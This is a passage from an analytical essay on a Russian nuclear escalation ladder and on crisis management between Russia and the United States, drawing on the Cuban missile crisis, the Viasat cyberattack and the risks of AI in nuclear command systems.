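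Stefanovich (2025), a Russian specialist outside the group, gives a reason to doubt that the exemption would hold. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, he argues that the great powers might agree to leave certain parts of the space infrastructure alone because they depend on it most, except possibly in a direct conflict between them. In the 2021 ladder, the warning satellites need protection during just such a conflict.

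Rung 8 may also become a smaller escalation over time. Stefanovich notes that countries are replacing large satellites with constellations of small ones and developing the ability to launch replacements at short notice. Losing a few satellites would then matter less, except where a warning system still relies on a few large ones.

One event in the war in Ukraine allows a rough test of the order. On 24 February 2022, as the invasion began, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and other European countries to a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The satellite was unharmed. Both Ukraine's armed forces and civilians used the network, and a German company lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

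The attack fits several rungs. Its apparent military purpose suggests rung 6 or 7, its effect on a satellite service suggests rung 8, and the damage to civilian users suggests rung 10. Its timing, in the first hours of the war, is compatible with the model because the authors allow for skipped rungs. Western governments condemned the attack but did not treat it as the start of a war in space, so disabling a satellite service from the ground seems to be a much smaller step than shooting down a satellite.

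The authors put the physical destruction and the functional defeat of satellites on the same rung. Stefanovich separates destructive from non-destructive attacks, which fits the Viasat case better. But that is only one case, and the NATO countries it affected were not at war with Russia. A similar attack on an American military network during a war might have brought a very different response.

### A submarine lost to an unknown attacker

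Rung 13 is the loss of a great power's missile submarine to conventional anti-submarine weapons, possibly used by "an unidentified third party". These submarines survive by keeping quiet, which also makes a loss hard to investigate. Commanders on shore might first learn of it from a missed message. It could take them weeks to find out whether the submarine had an accident or was attacked, who attacked it, and whether the attacker knew what it was sinking. Meanwhile, in the middle of a nuclear crisis, the government would have to decide whether its other submarines were in danger.

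Kokoshin wrote in 2024 that a large share of Russia's nuclear-powered attack submarines are assigned to protect its missile submarines. An enemy hunting these escorts in a conventional war would be operating close to the missile submarines and could sink one by mistake.

The third party is harder to explain. Reach guesses that the authors may have imagined an unmanned submersible, but says their meaning is not clear. Kokoshin had at least thought about unmanned underwater craft, since Mehdiyeva reports that his 2018 book discussed Russia's Poseidon system. He was interested in it as a deterrent, not as a way to hunt submarines. Very few states can find a missile submarine, so the culprit would most likely be another major power hiding its involvement.

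There are more possible suspects in cyberspace. Stefanovich points out that non-state groups can easily obtain malicious software, and that any state could exploit this. Rung 13 covers only conventional anti-submarine weapons. The ladder has no rung for a cyber operation that cuts a submarine off from its orders, though this could also weaken its owner's ability to retaliate, without killing anyone.

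### What the authors have written about AI

None of the 17 definitions mentions artificial intelligence. Kokoshin's 2024 article does not mention it either, and he comes closest when he calls for using computer modelling to work through deterrence scenarios. Mehdiyeva mentions AI once in her review of the 2018 book, as a technology that, like cyberweapons, makes war more multifaceted.

Kokoshin addressed the subject more directly in 2019. He saw uses for AI at every stage of military decision-making, from gathering information to comparing options and checking that units had carried out their orders. He hoped it would let commanders complete the cycle quickly enough to stay ahead. He mentioned the idea that AI might change war as much as combat aircraft or even atomic weapons had, and said it needed careful research. He also called for special studies of the risks, particularly those of autonomous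 systems, but he did not discuss escalation.

Kokoshin expected AI to help recognise cyberattacks on military and civilian targets early, which might reassure the owner of the disabled launcher about the rest of the brigade. He also stressed that these systems learn from precedents and need as full a set of past cases as possible. No such set exists for the upper half of the escalation ladder, because no two great powers have fought a war at that level.

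Baluyevsky and Pukhov's *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (January 2026) is mostly about drones. They argue that the ability to use drones has grown faster than the ability to defend against them, mainly because components have become smaller and cheaper and networks have improved. AI will matter too, they write, but "will likely remain secondary for a long time". They were comparing the causes of a change on the battlefield, so the remark is weak evidence of what Baluyevsky thinks about AI in nuclear command.

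Other researchers have covered the subject in more depth. Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025) compares recent Russian writing on AI and military power with the Chinese debate. Stefanovich, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, reports that Russia uses or plans to use AI to improve its missile-warning system and make its control of nuclear weapons more resilient. AI may therefore already be part of the systems that the 2021 authors wanted attackers to leave alone.

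### What a ladder of targets and weapons can show about AI

In the American debate, Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that AI in nuclear systems might make war more likely by miscalculating, causing accidents, speeding up fighting, or bypassing the points at which a human could stop the escalation. He adds that the relationship between AI and stability may change as people gain experience with these systems. Stefanovich similarly expects wider use to improve understanding of AI's limitations.

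Shorter decision time is especially hard to show on the 2021 ladder, because its rungs are defined by target and weapon and don't record how long anyone had to think. Two wars could pass through rungs 6, 7 and 8 in the same order, one in two months and the other in an afternoon, and look identical on the ladder. The faster war would be far more dangerous, because neither government would have time to investigate a disabled launcher or a missing submarine.

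Another problem is advice that nobody can check. Suppose a warning system reports a 70 per cent chance that a satellite failure is the start of an attack, but its operators cannot find out why. The conflict has not moved up the escalation ladder, but the government may act as if it had. Stefanovich argues that more openness about how armed forces use decision-support systems, including those for early warning, would help governments discuss these issues. He also observes that people have often approved what AI-assisted systems suggested, and cites Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza. Requiring a person to approve each decision may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

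AI could also threaten the forces a state needs to strike back after a nuclear attack. Stefanovich lists large constellations of reconnaissance satellites, with AI to analyse their data, among the technologies now spreading into space. Kokoshin is confident that nobody could disarm Russia, partly because its mobile launchers and submarines are concealed. If AI made them much easier to find, Russia might start to fear a disarming strike even though nobody had attacked anything and the two countries were not yet on rung 1.

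AI is much easier to place on the ladder when it is used as a weapon. An AI-planned cyberattack on a government ministry during a large war belongs at rung 10. An autonomous craft that sinks a missile submarine belongs at rung 13, whose definition already allows for accidents.

Kokoshin's earlier image of a "potential barrier" between peace and war is more useful for understanding AI's other effects. Faster decisions, unexplained warnings and exposed missiles would all lower the barrier, so a smaller incident could start a war while the crisis stayed on the same rung of the escalation ladder.

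## How the authors would halt or reverse escalation

Kokoshin and his co-authors propose two main ways to stop a crisis from escalating. In the 2021 book, they want Russian and American officers to stay in constant contact so that neither side misreads the other. In his 2024 article, Kokoshin also wants Russia to deter its opponent from escalating further by demonstrating force and, during a war, threatening conventional missile strikes. These approaches can work together, but they can also conflict, because the officers would have to explain each demonstration of force to the other side.

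### Constant contact between soldiers

According to Reach, the authors fear that a few seemingly small events could coincide and cause a war that neither nuclear power wanted. They therefore call for permanent channels of communication. They write that it is "difficult to overestimate the importance of constant contacts" between professional soldiers, from the chief of the Russian General Staff and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff down to lower levels.

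The Cuban missile crisis shows what such a coincidence might look like. On 27 October 1962 Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, and Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to strike the United States first. Kokoshin (2012) recounts in *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis in the Context of Strategic Stability* that four Soviet submarines were in the region that month, carrying nuclear torpedoes that had no electronic locks. Some of their compartments were as hot as 50 degrees Celsius. He also quotes the American political scientist Graham Allison, who said that individual Turkish pilots could have flown NATO aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs to Moscow. Neither Khrushchev nor President Kennedy could be sure of controlling all of this.

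Sokov (2023), in *De-Escalation and Crisis Management in U.S.-Russian Relations*, distinguishes three uses of communication. One side can prevent a crisis by explaining an action before the other misinterprets it. During a crisis, the two sides can clarify or reverse whatever triggered it and prevent further clashes. They can also negotiate about the conditions that produced the crisis. Contact between officers suits the first two uses. A general can explain that a bomber strayed off course, but he has no authority to offer to withdraw missiles from an ally's territory, which is roughly how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended.

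### What Kokoshin learned from Cuba

Kokoshin's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is mostly about civilians. The main channel ran between the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. In two informal channels, the head of the KGB's Washington station talked to a television correspondent close to the Kennedys, and a Soviet military intelligence officer, Georgii Bolshakov, met or telephoned Robert Kennedy 31 times between May 1961 and December 1962. Kokoshin thinks these channels worked because messages arrived quickly and complete, and the people who carried them added little speculation.

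The channels also had opponents in both governments. The State Department was jealous of Bolshakov's channel, the FBI watched him more closely, and his own superiors disliked that it bypassed the chain of command. The Soviet leadership eventually told Dobrynin to deal with Robert Kennedy directly. A private line between two officials is therefore hard to keep open for years, which is an argument for the permanent contacts that the 2021 authors want.

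Gaining time mattered as much as contact. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a naval blockade, which the Americans called a "quarantine". This postponed a decision on the air strikes that senior US officers favoured. The navy applied the blockade selectively and let some Soviet civilian ships through. Because the navy's standard blockade procedures did not suit a nuclear crisis, McNamara followed the movements of individual American ships, which annoyed the navy. Kokoshin approves of this close control, although Mehdiyeva reports that in 2018 he worried about politicians who stifle their officers' initiative. He may think a nuclear crisis justifies control that would be a mistake in an ordinary war.

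After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline. Kokoshin thinks it reduces distortion, lets leaders negotiate directly and saves them time. But leaders can still use a hotline to deceive each other. Until the Americans could prove otherwise, Soviet officials used the channels that existed during the crisis to insist that the weapons in Cuba were only "defensive". Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko repeated this in Washington on 18 October 1962, four days after an American aircraft had photographed the launch sites. Kokoshin reports the episode but doesn't draw the lesson that a government that has used a channel to mislead will find it harder to reassure anyone through it later.

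Kokoshin is also cautious about how far the success of 1962 can be repeated. In his 2018 book, he recalls American scholars who thought that another president, such as Lyndon Johnson, might have let the crisis end in a nuclear exchange. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Georgy Kornienko, who credited the personal qualities of both leaders and warned that nobody could count on such an outcome every time. He also quotes the political scientist Viktor Kremenyuk, who admired how Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided any sense of defeat.

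Kokoshin's 2012 paper mentions Soviet officers who found the American inspections of ships leaving Cuba humiliating and promised themselves that it would never happen again. He attributes the rapid growth of the Soviet intercontinental missile force after the Cuban missile crisis partly to this "syndrome".

### More specific proposals

Reach does not report any detailed agreement that the 2021 authors want, and his account of their crisis management does not cover cyber operations or satellites beyond the limits in the ladder itself. Baranovsky and colleagues, a group of five that includes a retired lieutenant general, are much more specific. They finished their article in the summer of 2022, a few months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, so they expected few new treaties soon and concentrated on technical measures.

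| Subject | Kokoshin and his co-authors | Baranovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | Constant contact, starting with the two top commanders | Regular calls that also include NATO's supreme commander in Europe |
| Local commanders | Contact at "various levels" | Direct lines between named commands, such as the US Sixth Fleet and Russia's Black Sea Fleet |
| Bomber flights | A means of deterrence | Notice to the other side of flights near its borders |
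| Exercises | A means of deterrence | Limits on size and perhaps a zone of 5–10 km from borders without any |
| Cyber operations | Limits on targets that loosen as a war grows | An agreement on preventing incidents |
| Satellites | Both sides spare those that warn of missile launches at rung 8 | Talks on how far nuclear and conventional forces should share communications and command systems |

President Putin first proposed the cyber agreement. It is modelled on a 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea, which sets rules for ships and aircraft that meet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two captains can identify each other's flags, while a government that finds malicious code in a network may not know who put it there. An agreement could still be useful if it gave the victim somebody to call before deciding how to respond.

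Baranovsky and colleagues worry about satellite systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If one side attacked such a system to disrupt a conventional campaign, the other might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear command. Separating the systems would reduce the danger, but it would be expensive. Some governments might also prefer to keep them together, since an enemy would hesitate to attack a satellite that nuclear forces depend on. The group recommends that military specialists from the different countries jointly weigh the advantages and disadvantages of separation.

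They would also have more warning time. If nuclear forces could survive an attack and still receive orders, a government would not need to launch its missiles on the first report of incoming ones. Kokoshin, however, wrote in 2024 that the threat to launch while the attacking missiles are still in flight is an important additional deterrent, and that Russia should develop the means to do it. This threat may deter a deliberate first strike better, but carrying it out leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

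### Channels and limits in late 2026

When Kokoshin's paper on Cuba came out in Russian in October 2012, he told TASS that the probability of another such crisis was very low. Contacts between the American and Russian armies were still fairly normal in 2019. That December General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met the Russian chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, in Switzerland. According to Garamone (2019), in *Top U.S., Russian Military Leaders Meet to Improve Mutual Communication*, the two had been speaking by telephone since October. The 2021 authors were therefore asking the armies to keep and extend an existing practice.

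The invasion of Ukraine nearly ended this contact. Gerasimov spoke to Milley's successor, General Charles Brown, on 27 November 2024 at Russia's request. The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Army Chiefs Hold Rare Call Amid Ukraine Escalation* (2024) describes direct contact between the two capitals as almost non-existent by then. The call came eight days after Russia published its new nuclear policy, so Moscow was making threats and holding talks at about the same time. In February 2026 US European Command announced that the two countries had agreed to restore a regular high-level military dialogue.

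Moscow and Washington can also communicate through older arrangements. They opened nuclear risk reduction centres under a 1987 agreement, and duty officers work there around the clock. Baranovsky and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the centres exchanged several thousand notices a year, many required by arms control treaties. A separate 1988 agreement covers notice of intercontinental and submarine-launched missile tests.

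New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *How the American "Best" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. By August, when the six months were over, the newspaper's source saw no dialogue and no point in new Russian initiatives.

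Since then the two governments have agreed on principles but not on numbers. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Blinova in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). Such a joint statement is useful, but it doesn't include procedures for a duty officer to follow when a bomber's flight is unexplained.

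### A last warning before nuclear use

"Pre-nuclear deterrence" is Kokoshin's main proposal for a war that contact has failed to prevent. As Kokoshin describes it in 2024, it would work roughly like this:

1. In peacetime, Russia shows that it has precise long-range missiles with conventional warheads, along with the satellites and reconnaissance needed to aim them.
2. It lets a potential attacker know that it might strike other targets as well as the forces deployed against Russia.
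3. During a war, it threatens to hit high-value targets. Kokoshin measures value by a target's importance to the enemy's security and war effort, more than by its price.
4. It presents this threat as an "act of last warning".
5. If the enemy continues, Russia uses relatively low-yield nuclear warheads against selected targets.

This would give a Russian leader who was losing a war something to try before using nuclear weapons. It would also give the enemy time to reconsider, as Khrushchev did during the blockade of Cuba. Kokoshin admits that this is in many respects much harder to arrange than nuclear deterrence, and he wants civilian and military specialists to work through many scenarios.

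His wording doesn't make clear whether the warning is the threat or the strikes themselves. Grammatically it is the threat, but he immediately discusses which targets the missiles should hit. A threat alone would not escalate the conventional fighting, though one that explicitly mentions nuclear weapons already belongs at rung 12. Actual strikes on important targets far from the front would probably also take the war to somewhere between rungs 9 and 11. The enemy would then have to decide whether to stop while its own public was demanding a response.

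The enemy would also have to recognise the warning. Kokoshin notes with approval that Russia has used precision missiles in Syria and Ukraine. After years of such strikes, one more salvo would not look like a last warning unless somebody explained it, so even this form of deterrence depends on a working channel of communication. The enemy might also mistake the missiles for nuclear ones in flight.

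The number of missiles required is another difficulty. In 2019 Major General A. E. Sterlin of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate and two colleagues, A. A. Protasov and S. V. Kreidin, published an article on strategic deterrence in the defence ministry's journal, *Military Thought*. They raised the possibility of using non-strategic nuclear weapons against energy supply. According to Reach, they reasoned that destroying such targets would take so many conventional missiles that these could not yet replace nuclear weapons. If they were right, Russia in 2019 could not have carried out the more ambitious versions of Kokoshin's threat. Both its production of missiles and the rate at which it fires them have changed a great deal since then.

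Kokoshin and his co-authors drew attention to Sterlin's proposal in 2021, although rung 15 of their own ladder confines limited nuclear strikes to military facilities and forces. Reach calls the proposal a departure from other Russian writing, but not a significant one. The difference would matter a good deal to people in the target country, since a nuclear strike on power stations might leave hospitals without power and cut off water supplies even if the explosion killed few people. Their government would also find it harder to treat such a strike as limited.

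### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

Western analysts use the phrase "escalate to de-escalate" for a supposed Russian plan to use a few nuclear weapons in a losing or stalled war to shock the enemy into stopping. Reach says that in 2021 Kokoshin and his co-authors repeated Russia's official denial that any such doctrine exists.

The idea did appear in Russian military writing. In 1999 V. I. Levshin, A. V. Nedelin and M. E. Sosnovsky published "On the use of nuclear weapons to de-escalate hostilities" in *Military Thought*. Kokoshin cites it in 2024 as an early statement of this role for nuclear weapons and doesn't object to it. He also quotes Sterlin and his colleagues, who wrote that nuclear weapons, together with long-range conventional ones, serve to deter, de-escalate and stop large non-nuclear threats, including those from coalitions. Baranovsky and colleagues also cite the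 1999 article, in a footnote on the intention that some Western experts attribute to Russia and that Russia firmly denies. Articles in a ministry's journal reflect discussion among officers and are only weak evidence of what the president has approved.

Russia's official nuclear policy, which Putin approved on 19 November 2024, can support either side of the argument over whether Russia plans to end a war with a nuclear strike. Kokoshin quotes its description of nuclear weapons as exclusively a means of deterrence, whose use would be an "extreme and forced measure". He also quotes its aim, once a war has started, of preventing escalation and ending the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia or its allies. A reader suspicious of Russia will see such a plan in this aim, but it could equally be a general statement of what any country would want from its deterrent.

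Reach thinks the dispute is largely semantic. Any country that escalates does so to win or end a war, and Russian doctrine allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack, whatever it is called. The 2021 text itself describes nuclear strikes on military facilities. But he adds that Russia probably imagines such a step only when defeat would threaten the state itself.

The timing of nuclear use affects what an opponent should do. If Russia planned to use nuclear weapons early to win easily, NATO would need to convince it that the plan would fail. If Russia would use them only to avoid collapse, NATO would do better to convince it that the alliance did not want to overthrow its government. The 2021 ladder fits the second case better, since it places nuclear use after 13 other rungs. Kokoshin's "last warning" fits it too, though he still recommends escalating to end a war. The authors'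 denial is therefore fair as a statement about official doctrine, but less convincing as a description of Kokoshin's own advice.

### When a show of force calms a crisis

Kokoshin wants Russia to make "strategic gestures" in peacetime to keep the other side alert to Russia's strength. He takes the term from the Soviet military theorist Alexander Svechin. His examples in the 2024 article include exercises with strategic nuclear forces, missile tests, bomber flights in particular areas, and proof that missile submarines can operate where navigation is difficult and enemies would struggle to find them. Together, the gestures should give professional observers on the other side the picture Russia wants them to have.

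Kokoshin asks Russia to put escalation and de-escalation into its defence plan, including gestures such as measured demonstrations of force for particular circumstances. Planning these demonstrations in advance helps because a government that improvises under pressure is more likely to choose one that is too strong. But officers may carry out a planned step just because it is in the plan, as the US Navy might have done with its blockade procedures in 1962.

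However, the authors also give exercises and bomber flights as examples of what happens at rung 3, in an escalating political crisis. The same flight could therefore count as deterrence in Kokoshin's article and escalation on his ladder. He gives only general guidance on telling the two apart. He says planners should understand how the opponent makes decisions, including the psychology and political culture of its leaders, and assess how each gesture would affect strategic stability, both overall and in the region. This is sensible, but an officer couldn't use it to tell whether a particular gesture was deterrence or escalation, and Reach doesn't report a better test from the 2021 book.

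Kokoshin's co-author Esin, who served in Cuba in 1962 as a young missile engineer, describes a case where shows of force backfired. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), published under the spelling Yesin, he writes that American exercises in the Caribbean in April and May 1962 removed any remaining doubt in the Kremlin that the United States meant to attack Cuba. Khrushchev then sent nuclear missiles to prevent an attack. In his 2018 book, Kokoshin similarly observes that in the years before 1914 many leaders saw threats in actions their opponents thought entirely harmless.

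Baranovsky and colleagues give examples in which threats helped. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, French president Charles de Gaulle told the Soviet ambassador that the Americans might use nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev heard the same from a trusted intelligence source. Khrushchev gave up on a complete blockade of West Berlin and built the wall instead. In the Middle East war of 1973, the American alert ended quickly partly because Moscow accepted a peacekeeping force without troops from any permanent member of the UN Security Council. In both cases the threatened side had an alternative, and in Berlin the warning came privately. The group concludes that a convincing nuclear threat can encourage de-escalation, but only under certain political conditions and together with other means.

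These cases suggest that a gesture is most likely to calm a crisis when the other side can tell it is not the start of an attack and has an acceptable way to back down. A bomber flight that Russia announced in advance would meet the first condition much better than a surprise flight. Russia would lose little by announcing the flight, because missile tests still impress foreign observers even though the two countries notify each other of them.

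Baranovsky and colleagues don't always follow this logic. To prevent escalation, they suggested in 2022 that Russia tell NATO it was ready to strike Western weapons gathered in Poland and Romania for delivery to Ukraine if Ukraine used such weapons against Russian territory. In November 2024 Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia, and Moscow responded by launching the Oreshnik at Ukraine. If Moscow had issued that warning, it would have had to choose between attacking a NATO country and showing that its threat was empty.
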